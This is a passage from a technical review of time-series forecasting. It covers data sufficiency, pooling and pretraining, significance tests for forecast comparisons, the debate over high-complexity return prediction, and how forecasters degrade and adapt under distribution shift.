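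In linear theory, the excess error is proportional to 1/n, so each doubling of the data should halve it. The following errors are invented to match that rule.

| Training history | Fitted error | Held-out error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| 6 months | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 12 months | 0.34 | 0.38 |

As the amount of data grows, the training error rises toward 0.36 and the held-out error falls toward it. Another 12 months of similar data would lower the held-out error by only about 0.01, and no amount would take this model below 0.36. If the curves had already met at 0.36, the researcher would need better inputs or a different model to reduce the error further. A network's curve may not follow 1/n exactly, but a held-out error that is still falling steeply at the full length of the record is good evidence that there is too little data.

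If the process has changed, the curve may flatten or turn upwards because the added months are outdated, even though more data from the current process would still help. To check, the researcher can train on stretches of equal length but different age. Suppose the latest six months give a held-out error of 0.40, the six months before them give 0.46, and all twelve together give 0.41. The older half is less useful, so the flat curve does not mean that the network has enough data. Ideally, the stretches should cover the same calendar months in different years, so that a seasonal difference is not mistaken for an effect of age, but the ETT training sets are too short for this.

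### Pooling related series and pretraining

When a longer history is unavailable, a forecaster can learn from other series. Suppose m series follow nearly the same rule, with independent noise. Fitting one set of weights to all of them reduces the excess error from σ²p/n to σ²p/(mn), but adds a bias B because the rules are not identical. With p/n = 0.10 and ten series, the excess falls from 0.10σ² to 0.01σ², so pooling helps if B is less than 0.09σ². The advantage shrinks as each series gets longer, because separate models then have less estimation error for pooling to remove.

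The noise is rarely independent. If the weights estimated from any two series separately have a correlation of r, then m series are worth only

$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)r}$$

independent ones. With r = 0.5, the seven ETT channels would count as 1.75. With r = 0.3, the 321 clients in the Electricity dataset would count as 3.3, and even an unlimited number would not exceed 3.4. Clients in the same region go through the same heat wave, so pooling them says a lot about how different households respond to it and little about other heat waves.

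Pretraining extends pooling to thousands of unrelated series. A time series foundation model learns common shapes from them, such as trends and daily cycles, and can then forecast a new series with no further training. This can make up for some of the missing history when the new series is short, but the gains over simple methods can be small, as with Tiny Time Mixers on ETTm1. Pretraining also cannot supply information specific to the new series, such as how one factory responds to its maintenance schedule. A good test score is unreliable if the pretraining collection contained the test data.

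Many users then fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on their own series, and the problem of short data returns. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *TimeRFT*, argue that ordinary supervised fine-tuning can overfit short records because it teaches the model to imitate every observed outcome, including the noise. Their alternative uses reinforcement learning:

1. The model samples several possible forecasts for each training window.
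2. Each part of each forecast receives a reward for its accuracy and for matching the local variability and frequencies of the real outcome.
3. Training makes the better-rewarded forecasts more likely, with a penalty for moving far from the pretrained model.
4. The method also selects training windows by how well the pretrained model already forecasts them, and avoids windows that are very easy or very hard.

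Li and colleagues report that their method forecasts more accurately than supervised fine-tuning across several tasks and amounts of training data. It is less clear why, because the rewards still come from comparing forecasts with a single noisy outcome. Much of the improvement may come from the penalty and the choice of windows, which supervised fine-tuning could also use.

A learning curve can show whether fine-tuning is worthwhile. The researcher scores the pretrained model without fine-tuning, then again after fine-tuning it on increasing amounts of the local history. If the fine-tuned model does worse than the original at every available length, the record is too short for that method of fine-tuning.

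### How uncertain a short test period leaves the score

Dependence between test windows also makes test scores less certain than they would be with the same number of independent windows. Suppose the squared errors of the 2,785 ETTh1 test windows at a horizon of 96 have a standard deviation of 0.30. If the windows were independent, the standard error of the test MSE would be 0.006. If they count as only 30 independent windows, one for each non-overlapping target, it is 0.055, which is larger than many published differences between models.

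The block bootstrap estimates this uncertainty by resampling blocks of consecutive test errors, which preserves most of the dependence between neighbouring errors.

1. Compute the error for every forecast origin and keep the errors in time order.
2. Choose a block length at least as long as the horizon, and longer if the errors remain correlated beyond it.
3. Pick random starting points and copy a block of errors from each, until the copied series is as long as the original.
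4. Average the copied errors.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 about 2,000 times, and take the range between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the averages as a 95% interval.

For a skill score, each resample should use the same blocks for the model and the baseline, and average their errors before computing the ratio. Several block lengths are worth trying, because blocks that are too short give intervals that are too narrow. The method fails at a horizon of 720 because the ETTh1 test period has only 2,161 windows. Each resample would contain about three blocks, so the interval would mostly reflect which of a few stretches were drawn. The only solution is to evaluate the forecaster over more years.

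Comparing two forecasters is often easier than measuring either one's error precisely, because both tend to do badly on the same days, so the difference between their errors varies less than either error does. The Diebold-Mariano test uses these paired differences.

1. For each of N forecast origins, compute $d_t$, the squared error of model A minus that of model B.
2. Compute the average difference $\bar d$.
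3. Compute the variance $\hat\gamma_0$ of the differences and their autocovariance $\hat\gamma_k$ at each delay k. If each forecast covers h intervals between origins, the differences usually stay correlated for up to h − 1 intervals.
4. Divide the average difference by its standard error:

$$\text{DM}=\frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\left(\hat\gamma_0+2\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_k\right)/N}}.$$

5. Compare the result with a standard normal distribution. A value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

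For example, suppose two models forecast the next three days (h = 3) from each of 120 daily origins. The average difference is 0.04, and the variance and first two autocovariances of the differences are 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01. Ignoring the autocovariances gives a statistic of 2.19, which looks significant. Including them reduces it to 1.39, which is not significant, and a common small-sample correction reduces it further to 1.36.

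The result applies only to the two sets of forecasts compared and does not account for variation between random seeds. The test is unreliable when the horizon covers a large part of the test period, because there are too few separate stretches from which to estimate the autocovariances. It also needs adjusting when one model is a special case of the other, as in the exchange-rate study discussed below.

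### The case for more parameters than observations

Everything so far suggests keeping the number of weights well below the number of independent observations. Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022), in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, argued for the opposite in financial forecasting. They predicted the US stock market's return over the next month, minus a safe interest rate, from 15 variables that included dividend yields, interest rates, inflation and the previous month's return. From these they generated "random Fourier features", each of which is the sine or cosine of a randomly weighted sum of the 15 variables, so there is no limit to how many can be made. Each month, they fitted a linear model on up to 12,000 such features, using only the latest 12 months of data. This model is equivalent to a two-layer neural network whose first layer keeps its random weights.

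They judged the forecasts by a trading strategy that holds stocks in proportion to the predicted return. They measured its performance mainly by the Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by its standard deviation. Kelly's (2025) lecture slides, *The Virtue of Complexity*, report an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.4 for the largest models and lower ratios for small ones. *The Virtue of Complexity Everywhere* (Kelly, Malamud and Zhou, 2022) extends the claim to other assets, including bonds, commodities and currencies.

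Kelly's explanation is that when the number of features equals the number of months, only one set of weights fits the training data exactly, and those weights are usually large and erratic. With more features, infinitely many sets fit exactly, and the method uses the one with the smallest weights. As features are added, these weights get smaller and the forecasts vary less. The model can also approximate a more complicated rule. He recommends using as many features as a computer can handle, along with a penalty on large weights, but warns that this does not justify adding arbitrary predictors.

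The error also falls beyond that point when the true weights are all zero, as Guo and colleagues point out, so the fall alone does not show that the model has found a signal. With zero weights, unrelated features of equal variance and large samples, the expected error is σ²/(1 − p/n) when there are fewer features than observations, and σ²(1 + 1/(p/n − 1)) when there are more.

| Features per observation (p/n) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 2 | 10 | 1,000 |
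|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected error ÷ σ², nothing to predict | 1.11 | 2.00 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 2.00 | 1.11 | 1.001 |

With 1,000 features per observation, the model's forecast has shrunk nearly to a constant, so it does almost no harm. A historical average would do at least as well. In the stock data, Guo and colleagues added an intercept and centred the features, which the original study had not done. From 1931 to 2020, the unpenalized model with 12,000 features had a skill of −0.01 relative to the average return of the previous 12 months. When they used validation data to choose the penalty, they selected the largest allowed value in 48% of months, and the median effective degrees of freedom were about 2.5.

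### What a forecast from 12 months contains

Nagel worked out what the 12,000-feature model does with so little data. Whenever a linear model has more features than observations and picks the smallest weights that fit exactly, its forecast is a weighted sum of the training outcomes:

$$\hat r_{t+1}=\sum_{k=1}^{12} w_k\, r_{t+1-k}.$$

The weight on each past return depends only on the predictors, mainly on how similar their values just before that return were to their current values. With decades of data, the model would average the returns that followed earlier periods like the present one. With 12 months of slowly changing predictors, the most similar month is nearly always the latest one, so the forecast becomes a recency-weighted average of past returns, which traders call momentum. The weights also shrink when the predictors are volatile, because their past values are then further from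 the current ones.

A simple rule that puts linearly declining weights on the past 12 returns and divides by the variance of the predictors should therefore do about as well, and it did. The table gives information ratios, which measure a strategy's return beyond what its market exposure explains, relative to the risk of that extra return.

| Data | 12,000 features | Simple momentum rule |
|---|---|---|
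| Real data | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Returns altered so that they tend to reverse | −0.19 | −0.43 |
| Predictors rebuilt with random signs on their monthly shocks | 0.23 | 0.39 |

The second and third rows show Nagel's tests of whether the complex model learns from its training data. In the second, a model that learned should have stopped following recent returns once they began to reverse, but the complex model kept following them and lost money. In the third, random signs destroyed most of the predictors' information about returns but preserved their persistence and changes in volatility, and the model did almost as well as before. The altered returns are noisier than real ones, so it is not surprising that the model failed to learn reversals from 12 months of data, but its loss shows that it follows momentum whether or not momentum exists.

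Guo and colleagues ran a similar test by replacing the features in each training window with a block from a randomly chosen period. About two-thirds of the 100 runs had a higher Sharpe ratio than the run on the real data. Momentum also worked much better in the first half of the record. Trading on the plain 12-month average gave a significant return beyond the market's from 1931 to 1974, but not from 1975 to 2020.

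The same test is useful outside finance. For any model that is linear in its training outcomes, a researcher can compute the weights $w_k$ and check whether they differ from those of a simple moving average. For a neural network, a similar test is to retrain it on predictors from the wrong period, as long as the look-back window does not contain the series being forecast.

### Whether 12 months could ever be enough

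There is also a theoretical objection to the claim that the model learned a complicated rule. Twelve observations determine the weights in only 12 of 12,000 directions and provide no information about the rest. Nagel calculated the annual Sharpe ratio that such a model would achieve if returns really did depend on all 12,000 features. It was 0.017 with a realistic amount of noise and only about 0.10 with no noise, compared with roughly 0.30 in the original study after adjusting for the market.

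*High-Dimensional Learning in Finance* (Fallahgoul, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from learning theory. Its lower bounds give the error that no method can avoid for a given signal strength, number of features and sample size. With 12,000 features and a signal that explains 2% to 3% of the variance of returns, the bound remains restrictive until the sample exceeds 25 to 30 years of monthly data. Such bounds describe the hardest problems in a class, and a real relationship could be easier to learn. But if a model succeeded for that reason, its success would not be evidence that using 12,000 features helps.

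In a related study that pooled thousands of individual stocks, performance was substantially better with 360 months of training data than with 12. Nagel takes this as a sign of real learning, and he does not reject complex models in general. The extra data came from both a longer history and many related series.

### The same method on exchange rates

Exchange rates are a hard test because economists have struggled since the 1980s to beat a random walk, which forecasts no change. *Virtue or Mirage* (Kilic, 2025) applied the 12,000-feature method to eight currencies against the dollar, with training windows of 12, 60 and 120 months and three sets of economic predictors. For two of those sets, the table below compares the median result over the eight currencies with what the formula for new inputs predicts for a linear model when nothing is predictable. Each figure is a skill score relative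 to the random walk.

| Predictors | Training window | Linear model, expected if nothing is predictable | Linear model, median result | 12,000 features, median result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 monetary variables | 12 months | −0.57 | −0.88 | −0.22 |
| 4 monetary variables | 60 months | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.11 |
| 7 monetary and other variables | 12 months | −1.75 | −4.76 | −0.14 |
| 7 monetary and other variables | 60 months | −0.13 | −0.24 | −0.21 |

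With 12 months of data, the complex model easily beat linear regression but lost to the random walk for every currency in the table. Comparing it with linear regression alone would be misleading, because seven unpenalized weights fitted to 12 observations are bound to forecast terribly, and the complex model won only because its forecasts stayed closer to zero. With 60 months, the linear model's estimation error had mostly gone, and so had the complex model's advantage. With 120 months and the seven variables, Kilic found that linear regression beat the random walk, while the complex model did worse than both.

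The random walk is a special case of the regression, with all weights at zero, so estimation noise puts the regression at a disadvantage even if its predictors are useful. Kilic therefore used the Clark-West test to judge whether the regression beat the random walk. The test corrects for the squared error that this noise is expected to add. When the baseline always forecasts zero, the corrected difference for each month reduces to $2y\hat y$, twice the forecast times the outcome. That is also twice the return of a strategy that trades in proportion to the forecast. For the British pound with 60 months and seven variables, the linear model passed this test convincingly, yet its skill was −0.14. Its forecasts tended to have the right sign but were too large, so their squared error was higher than that of forecasting no change. A stock-market model can have a positive Sharpe ratio and negative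 skill for the same reason.

### The reply from Kelly and Malamud

In the abstract of their reply, *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly and Malamud (2025) maintain that the criticisms "ultimately have little bearing" on the original theory or findings. They distinguish nominal complexity, the number of features per observation, from effective complexity, which accounts for shrinkage. According to Kilic, they also show that the benefit depends on the ratio of features to observations, so it should fade as the training window grows. This fits the exchange-rate results but doesn't explain why the complex model lost to the random walk in the shortest windows, where its ratio was highest.

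The two sides also disagree about a placebo test. Kelly and Malamud replaced the real predictors with equally persistent artificial ones, and the complex model no longer performed well, which suggests that the real predictors contain information about returns. Nagel objects that their artificial predictors had constant volatility. Changes in volatility set the size of the model's bets, so removing them would hurt performance even if the model had learned nothing from the real predictors. His own version kept those changes, and performance barely fell. His test seems better for deciding whether the model learns from its 12 months of returns, though he acknowledges that his artificial predictors could still carry some information through their volatility.

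A later paper by the same group changes the argument. Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, accept that models with many parameters learn poorly from short samples, and conclude that poor test results understate how predictable a series really is. They measure the shortfall with a quantity $\hat{\mathcal L}$, the sum of the squared weights that a forecast places on the training outcomes, averaged over the test period. If nothing is predictable and the noise has constant variance, a model's skill relative to forecasting zero should be about $-\hat{\mathcal L}$. A better result than that implies some real predictability, and the share of variance that the best possible forecast could explain is at least

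$$\frac{\text{measured skill}+\hat{\mathcal L}}{1+\hat{\mathcal L}}.$$

With a measured skill of −0.05 and $\hat{\mathcal L}$ = 0.30, the bound is 0.25/1.30, or 19%. For US stock returns, Chen and colleagues estimate that at least 20% of the variance is predictable in principle, while the best models predict 1% to 2% at the monthly horizon.

That estimate is hard to believe, because under Nagel's formula an investor who knew the true rule would earn an annual Sharpe ratio of about 1.4, against roughly 0.5 for holding the market. The bound also assumes that the noise has constant variance and is independent of the predictors, but stock returns alternate between calm and turbulent periods. If a model puts less weight on past returns in turbulent periods, as Nagel found for the 12,000-feature model, less noise enters its forecasts than the formula assumes. Its skill would then exceed $-\hat{\mathcal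 L}$, and the bound would be positive, even with nothing to predict. Researchers applying the bound to another series can check for this by computing it on simulated data with the same changes in volatility and no signal.

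## When the test period differs from the training period

A forecaster trained on plenty of independent data can still do badly if the series later changes. The remedy depends on the kind of change. Suppose a solar power plant's forecaster predicts tomorrow's output from the past week's output and a sunshine forecast.

| Change | Example | Effect on the old forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Level or scale | The owner doubles the number of panels | Forecasts on the old scale are too low, though the daily pattern is the same |
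| Covariate shift | Clear days become more common | Error rises if the forecaster was always worse on clear days |
| Concept shift | The grid operator starts limiting output on sunny Sundays | The same inputs now lead to a lower output |
| Harder future | Broken cloud replaces steady weather | Even the best forecast has larger errors |

Covariate shift is a change in P(X), the distribution of inputs, and concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), the distribution of outcomes for a given input. Zhao, Liu and Prakash (2025), in *Tackling Time-Series Forecasting Generalization via Mitigating Concept Drift*, call these "temporal shift" and "concept drift", and other papers use other names. Real changes usually combine several kinds of shift.

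### Irreducible error and distance from the best forecast

For squared error, an exact identity separates a harder future from a worse forecast. Let μ be the mean of the outcome Y given everything known at the forecast origin, and let f be the forecast. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(Y-f)^2\right]=\underbrace{\text{Var}(Y)}_{\text{irreducible error}}+\underbrace{(f-\mu)^2}_{\text{squared distance from the best forecast}},$$

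where the mean and variance are those given the information at the origin. To prove it, write Y − f as (Y − μ) + (μ − f) and square. The cross term is 2(Y − μ)(μ − f). Its average is zero, because μ − f is already fixed at the origin and Y − μ averages zero.

The earlier autoregressive series (coefficient 0.9, noise variance 0.19, mean 0) shows how the terms behave. Suppose a one-step forecaster has learned its rule exactly and then the series changes.

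| Change after training | Irreducible error | Squared distance | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.190 | 0 | 0.190 |
| Mean rises from 0 to 2 | 0.190 | 0.040 | 0.230 |
| Coefficient falls from 0.9 to 0.5 | 0.190 | 0.041 | 0.231 |
| Noise variance doubles | 0.380 | 0 | 0.380 |

The noisier series has by far the largest error, but retraining could not reduce it. The new mean and the new coefficient add almost the same error at one step. At 24 steps, the squared distance is 3.39 for the new mean and 0.002 for the new coefficient, because a forecast that far ahead is almost equal to the old mean.

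Covariate shift does not raise this forecaster's error, because its forecasts are correct for every input. If it had learned a coefficient of 0.95 instead, its squared distance from the correct forecast would be 0.0025x² for an input x, which is 0.0025 at x = 1 and 0.0225 at x = 3. A test period with more extreme inputs would then raise its error even if the rule stayed the same.

The distance also includes error caused by missing information. Without the day of the week as an input, the solar forecaster can't anticipate the Sunday limits, however well it is trained. On real data μ is unknown, and refitting on the test period gives only a rough estimate of the two parts.

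### Stress tests with a known best forecast

*Beyond Average Error through Oracle-Informed Stress Tests for Time-Series Forecasting* (September 2026) measured both terms of the identity on simulated series, where the best forecast is known. Each test compares two simulated environments that share a random seed, forecast origin and horizon but differ in one named setting, such as how often the series switches between regimes. The evaluator computes the best forecast from the known generator and never shows it to the forecasters being tested. The rise in expected error between the two environments splits into a rise in irreducible error and a rise in distance.

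The main experiment covered 24 forecasters: 15 trained on the simulated series, five pretrained models used without further training, and four statistical methods. Each received 512 past values and forecast up to 192 steps. Three controls with known answers tested the procedure itself:

- With identical data in both environments, every measured change was zero.
- With larger noise around the same predictable signal, the procedure attributed all but 0.2% of the added error to irreducible error.
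- With the latest value hidden from an autoregressive forecaster, it attributed all of the added error to distance.

Raw error was a poor guide to forecast quality. When regimes switched more often, 14 of the 24 forecasters had a higher mean squared error even though their forecasts were closer to the best forecast. In another test, where past outliers raised the later variance, 19 had a higher raw error but a lower error relative to the variance of the best forecast.

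The clearest result came from a simulated system of four channels, each influencing its neighbours. The researchers trained six forecasters, then raised the strength of the influence from 0.18 to 0.26, 0.34 or 0.42. Depending on the forecaster and the size of the change, 0.7% to 3.9% of the added error came from forecasts moving further from the best possible forecast. In a second system with eight channels, the range was 0.8% to 3.0%. Retraining could have removed very little of the added error in either system.

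Applying those percentages to real series would be a mistake. Both systems were linear with normally distributed noise, and the change strengthened the links between channels, which makes each shock spread further and so raises irreducible error. The share of added error that comes from the old forecaster's distance from the new best forecaster also depends on the size of the change and the horizon. For example, if an autoregressive series with variance 1 has its coefficient rise from 0.50 to 0.52 while its noise stays the same, that share is 3% in two-step forecasts. If the coefficient rises to 0.60, it is 15%. In one-step forecasts it is 100% for either change, because the irreducible error has not moved.

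The identity holds only for squared error, and the method needs a known generator. Some of the other patterns were also unstable. The researchers fixed five hypotheses in advance and tested them on fresh simulated data, and only one held in all three new batches.

### Error by date and by age of the model

Plotting error against both calendar date and time since training is a useful first step on real data. For a single trained model, date and time since training increase together, so separating their effects requires several models with different training cut-offs. The errors below are invented.

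| Training data end in | Error in April | Error in May | Error in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| April | – | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| May | – | – | 0.30 |

May was hard to forecast, since even a fresh model had an error of 0.40. The March model's age accounts for only 0.02 of its error in May, but 0.08 in June. Plotting the March model alone would have hidden this increase, because its total error was lower in June than in May.

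In *Prepared for the Unknown*, Poenaru-Olaru, van 't Hof and colleagues (2025) plotted the weekly errors of a model that the Dutch bank ING uses to predict the processor and memory load of its servers. The model uses boosted decision trees, but a network could be diagnosed in the same way. Without retraining, the model's error rose gradually on five of eight memory series but fluctuated only slightly on most processor series. On one processor series, the error jumped in the first weeks and then fell again without retraining, probably because the load had returned to its earlier behaviour.

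### Comparing the two periods directly

Autocorrelation is worth comparing between the training and test periods because it determines the best linear forecaster. Once the mean is removed, the best weights for a look-back window L and horizon H depend only on the autocorrelations at lags up to L + H − 1. If these are the same in both periods, the old linear weights are still the best. Autocorrelation estimates are noisy, so the researcher should also compare two stretches within the training period to see how much they differ when little has changed.

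A classifier can look for any difference between periods, including ones nobody thought to measure:

1. Label each input window "old" or "new".
2. Train a classifier to predict the label, holding out whole blocks of time from both periods.
3. Measure how often it ranks a random new window above a random old one in the held-out blocks. A result near 50% means it can't tell the periods apart, and 100% means it always can.
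4. Repeat the exercise on two stretches of the training period as a control.
5. Train it again with the target values added to each window.

If P(Y|X) has not changed, giving a classifier the targets as well as the inputs does not help it tell the training period from the test period. A clear improvement from adding the targets therefore points to concept shift or a change in noise. A high score on inputs alone does not mean the forecaster will perform badly, because almost any classifier can separate July from January, and a forecaster may handle both well.

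### Splitting lost performance into covariate and concept parts

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, use a formula that assigns the change in average error to the two kinds of shift. Let period 0 be the old one and period 1 the new one. Let $Z_d(x)$ be the forecaster's average error on input x in period d, and let $\mathbb{E}_d$ be an average over the inputs of period d. Then

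$$\mathbb{E}_1[\ell]-\mathbb{E}_0[\ell]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_1[Z_0]-\mathbb{E}_0[Z_0]}_{\text{covariate part}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_1[Z_1-Z_0]}_{\text{concept part}},$$

where ℓ is the error of a single forecast. The covariate part is the change that would have occurred if only the mix of inputs had changed. For example, suppose the solar forecaster has these errors:

| | Share of days, old | Share of days, new | Error, old | Error, new |
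|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear days | 20% | 50% | 4 | 6 |
| Cloudy days | 80% | 50% | 1 | 1 |

The average error rises from 1.6 to 3.5. If only the mix of days had changed, and the error on each type of day had stayed the same, the average would have been 2.5. Covariate shift therefore accounts for 0.9 of the increase and concept shift for the other 1.0.

With real windows, the classifier can be used to estimate the missing quantity $\mathbb{E}_1[Z_0]$. If it gives an old window a probability p of being new, that window's error gets a weight proportional to p/(1 − p), so that the weighted old windows resemble the new mix. The old errors must come from held-out blocks inside the training period, or the concept part will include overfitting.

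The method assumes that every kind of input in the new period also occurred in the old one. If the old period had no clear days, the method has no old error to reweight for them. It also assumes that the inputs include every relevant variable. If public holidays become more common and the forecaster has no calendar input, this change in the mix of days will appear as concept shift. The split also depends on the order of the two steps. In the example, changing the errors first and the mix second gives a concept part of 0.4 and a covariate part of 1.5.

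The concept-shift part of the gap includes any increase in noise for a given input, which would have hurt a new model just as much, so it does not measure how outdated the weights are. A researcher who finds a large concept-shift part still needs to refit the model to learn whether retraining would help.

An average can also hide a large drop in performance in a small group. Singh and colleagues therefore test whether either kind of shift has reduced performance by more than a chosen tolerance in any group above a minimum size. For a forecaster, natural groups include weekends, particular hours and individual sensors.

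### Why raw distances failed in a traffic study

Monitoring software often measures the distance between the old and new distributions of raw values and raises an alarm when it is large. In *Severe but Harmless*, Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026) tested whether such distances predict a loss of accuracy. They used three traffic datasets and two pretrained forecasters, Chronos-2 and TimesFM, without further training. In each dataset they compared weekdays with weekends, peak with off-peak hours, and sensors in one area with sensors in another, for a total of nine shifts.

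The main measure was the Wasserstein-1 distance, the average gap between the two sets of values after sorting each from smallest to largest. The table gives this distance and the change in Chronos-2's mean absolute error. METR-LA and PEMS-BAY contain speeds and LargeST-SD contains vehicle counts, so distances are comparable only within a row.

| Dataset | Weekday to weekend | Peak to off-peak | Different sensors |
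|---|---|---|---|
| METR-LA | 4.3, error −2% | 6.8, error −28% | 5.5, error +19% |
| PEMS-BAY | 4.2, error −51% | 7.4, error −53% | 3.5, error −20% |
| LargeST-SD | 55.1, error +29% | 142.2, error −34% | 92.6, error −26% |

In every dataset, the off-peak hours had the largest distance, but forecasting was easier during those hours. Weekends in LargeST-SD had the smallest distance in their dataset and the largest increase in error of all nine shifts. TimesFM's error rose by 8% on those weekends. Two other measures, the difference in means and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic (the largest gap between two cumulative distributions), did no better.

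Part of this reflects how hard each period is to forecast, so Bishi and colleagues repeated the comparison using skill relative to a historical average. The rank correlation between distance and loss went from −0.47 to 0.02. The LargeST-SD weekends still had the largest loss of skill, and the plain historical average beat both pretrained models on them. Nine shifts are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, and all the data are traffic data. Bishi and colleagues also cite a study that found a correlation above 0.60 between Wasserstein distance and error across separate datasets, where series differ much more.

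Chronos-2's weekend failure was almost entirely on Saturdays, when its error was 67% higher than on weekdays. On Sundays it was only 2% higher. This is probably because the look-back window covered 128 hours. At noon on a Saturday, it reached back only to early Monday and contained no earlier weekend day, but by Sunday it included Saturday. Shortening the window to 48 or 24 hours did not solve the problem, and the published tests did not include a window longer than a week.

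### What instance normalization removes

Both pretrained models normalize each input window, which makes them indifferent to the changes that dominate a raw distance. The proof takes a few lines. Let $\bar{x}$ and $s$ be the mean and standard deviation of the window x, let z be the normalized window, and let g be whatever the network does between normalizing and reversing it. Then

$$z=\frac{x-\bar{x}}{s},\qquad f(x)=\bar{x}+s\,g(z).$$

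Now multiply the whole series by a positive number a and add b. The window's mean becomes $a\bar{x}+b$ and its standard deviation becomes $as$. The normalized window z is therefore exactly what it was before, and so is the output of g. Reversing the normalization gives

$$f(ax+b)=(a\bar{x}+b)+as\,g(z)=a\,f(x)+b.$$

If the series only moves up by b, the forecast and the outcome both move up by b, so the error stays the same even though the Wasserstein-1 distance between the periods is |b|, which can be arbitrarily large. If the scale changes by a factor a, the forecaster's error and the error of repeating the last value are both multiplied by a, so skill relative to that baseline is unchanged.

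The result applies once the whole window is at the new level. If a series jumped by 2 24 steps ago, the mean of a 96-step window has risen by only 0.5.

In *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization*, Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues (2026) trained PatchTST with and without the method and tested both versions on later dates and on users or sensors outside the training data. The results below compare the method with ordinary scaling by the training mean and standard deviation, using 168 past steps to forecast the next 24.

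| Dataset | Ordinary scaling, test MSE | Instance normalization, test MSE | With the loss also computed on normalized values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 23.55 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Solar | 2.35 | 1.31 | 1.30 |
| Traffic | 6.51 | 7.30 | 7.27 |

The gain on Electricity is very large because its clients differ so much in size. On Traffic, where levels and scales differ little between sensors and periods, normalization made forecasts worse at all four combinations of window and horizon, by 12% to 19%. This is probably because it discards the window's level, which helps predict what comes next. Removing the original method's learned scale and offset made almost no difference.

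Normalizing each input window removes information about its level, which matters whenever a series has a limit. Suppose a solar plant can deliver at most 100 kilowatts, and two input windows contain 20, 40, 60 and 60, 80, 100. Both normalize to −1, 0, 1, so the network must produce the same normalized forecast for both. If it continues the rise, it forecasts a plausible 80 for the first window and an impossible 120 for the second.

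Normalization cannot correct for changes in the length of a cycle, in the autocorrelations, or in the effect of an outside input. Zhao and colleagues also distinguish such changes from those that normalization can fix, and they treat normalization as a preliminary step. Their method for concept shift then looks for patterns in related series whose relationship to the target stays stable over time.

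Bishi and colleagues trained Graph WaveNet, a network that uses the road links between sensors, on weekdays only. Normalizing each window narrowed the relative gap between weekday and weekend error from 43% to 26% in one run, but average weekend error over three runs rose from 24.7 to 27.9 vehicles per 15 minutes. The gap shrank because weekday error rose even more.

### When retraining helps

Retraining helps when the new data contain the changed behaviour. Bishi and colleagues tested versions of Graph WaveNet, each trained on the same amount of data, on weekends in LargeST-SD. The error was 15.4 after training on a random sample that included weekends, 15.6 after training on weekends alone, and 29.3 after training on weekdays alone. A larger or newer training set without weekends would not have helped.

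They found a partial remedy that required no retraining, which was to use different models for weekdays and weekends. Using validation data from each regime, they chose the best available model, which was Chronos-2 for weekdays and the historical average for weekends. The weekend error fell to 21.6, compared with 26.1 for Chronos-2 and 23.8 for TimesFM. This works only because the dates of weekends are known in advance.

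When changes don't follow a known schedule, practitioners usually retrain either at fixed intervals or when a detector signals a change. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues compared the two approaches on 16 series from ING. Their detector computes eight features of the latest two weeks of data, including variance and autocorrelation, and compares them with those of an eight-week reference period. If the detector raises an alarm, they retrain the model on all available data at the end of that week.

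Retraining after a drift detector's alarms at least halved the number of retrainings on every series compared with a monthly schedule. Accuracy improved on seven series, stayed the same on one and worsened on eight, with an average loss of less than 1%. The worst result was a 19% higher error on a memory series with frequent, short changes. After each alarm, the detector pauses until it has a new reference period, and it probably missed further changes during the pause. The retraining after the alarm also came too early to include much of the new pattern. The researchers recommend a fixed schedule for series of this kind. Sixteen series from one bank are limited evidence, but the same mechanism would affect any detector that needs a waiting period.

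### Updating a forecaster while it is in use

Test-time adaptation updates a small part of the forecaster, or a correction added to its output, as each new outcome arrives. But the full outcome of an H-step forecast is known only H steps later. If the forecaster predicts 24 hours ahead and a new regime lasts 48 hours, the first complete target from inside the regime is available only when the regime is half over. If the regime lasts less than 24 hours, an update based on complete targets comes too late.

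Fentazi, Ameur and Ksentini (2026), in *Training on the Future*, checked four published methods by modifying the released code so that an update could use a 24-step outcome only once 24 steps had passed. In the older protocol, an update could use the outcome after one step, when 23 of its values did not yet exist. This inflated the apparent gains of simple adaptation methods by up to 110%. On ETTh2, three simple methods seemed to beat repeating the last value, but none did once the researchers enforced the delay.

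When outcomes arrived after realistic delays, all four published adaptation methods improved forecasts on ETTm1. On ETTh2, Weather, Electricity and Traffic, the largest statistically significant improvement over the unadapted model was 0.5%, and at least one method made forecasts significantly worse on each of these four datasets. With even longer delays on ETTh2, every method that had a measurable effect made forecasts worse.

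Fentazi and colleagues also built a much simpler correction that uses linear regression on the network's forecast, the latest value and the seasonal repeat, refitted at every step. They run six copies of the regression that discount older data at different rates. The fastest halves the weight of an observation every 69 steps, and the slowest weights all past data equally. The final forecast is the median of the six corrected forecasts and the original one. Using only the copy with the best recent results was much worse, because a copy that had started to fail stayed in use until its errors were observed.

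The following results are for DLinear with the minimum delay.

| Dataset | Frozen DLinear | Better of last value and seasonal repeat | DLinear with the median correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh2 | 1.29 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| ETTm1 | 1.53 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Weather | 1.41 | 1.04 | 0.80 |
| Traffic | 1.40 | 0.78 | 0.60 |

The improvements are large, but the frozen model was worse than a naive forecast on every dataset. It had trained on only the first 25% of each record and then forecast the last 70%. Much of the improvement therefore came from correcting a weak model, and better initial training might have achieved the same. The way a model was trained could change its frozen error by a factor of up to 25, more than any measured effect of adaptation. This is a good reason to fix the training before adding adaptation.

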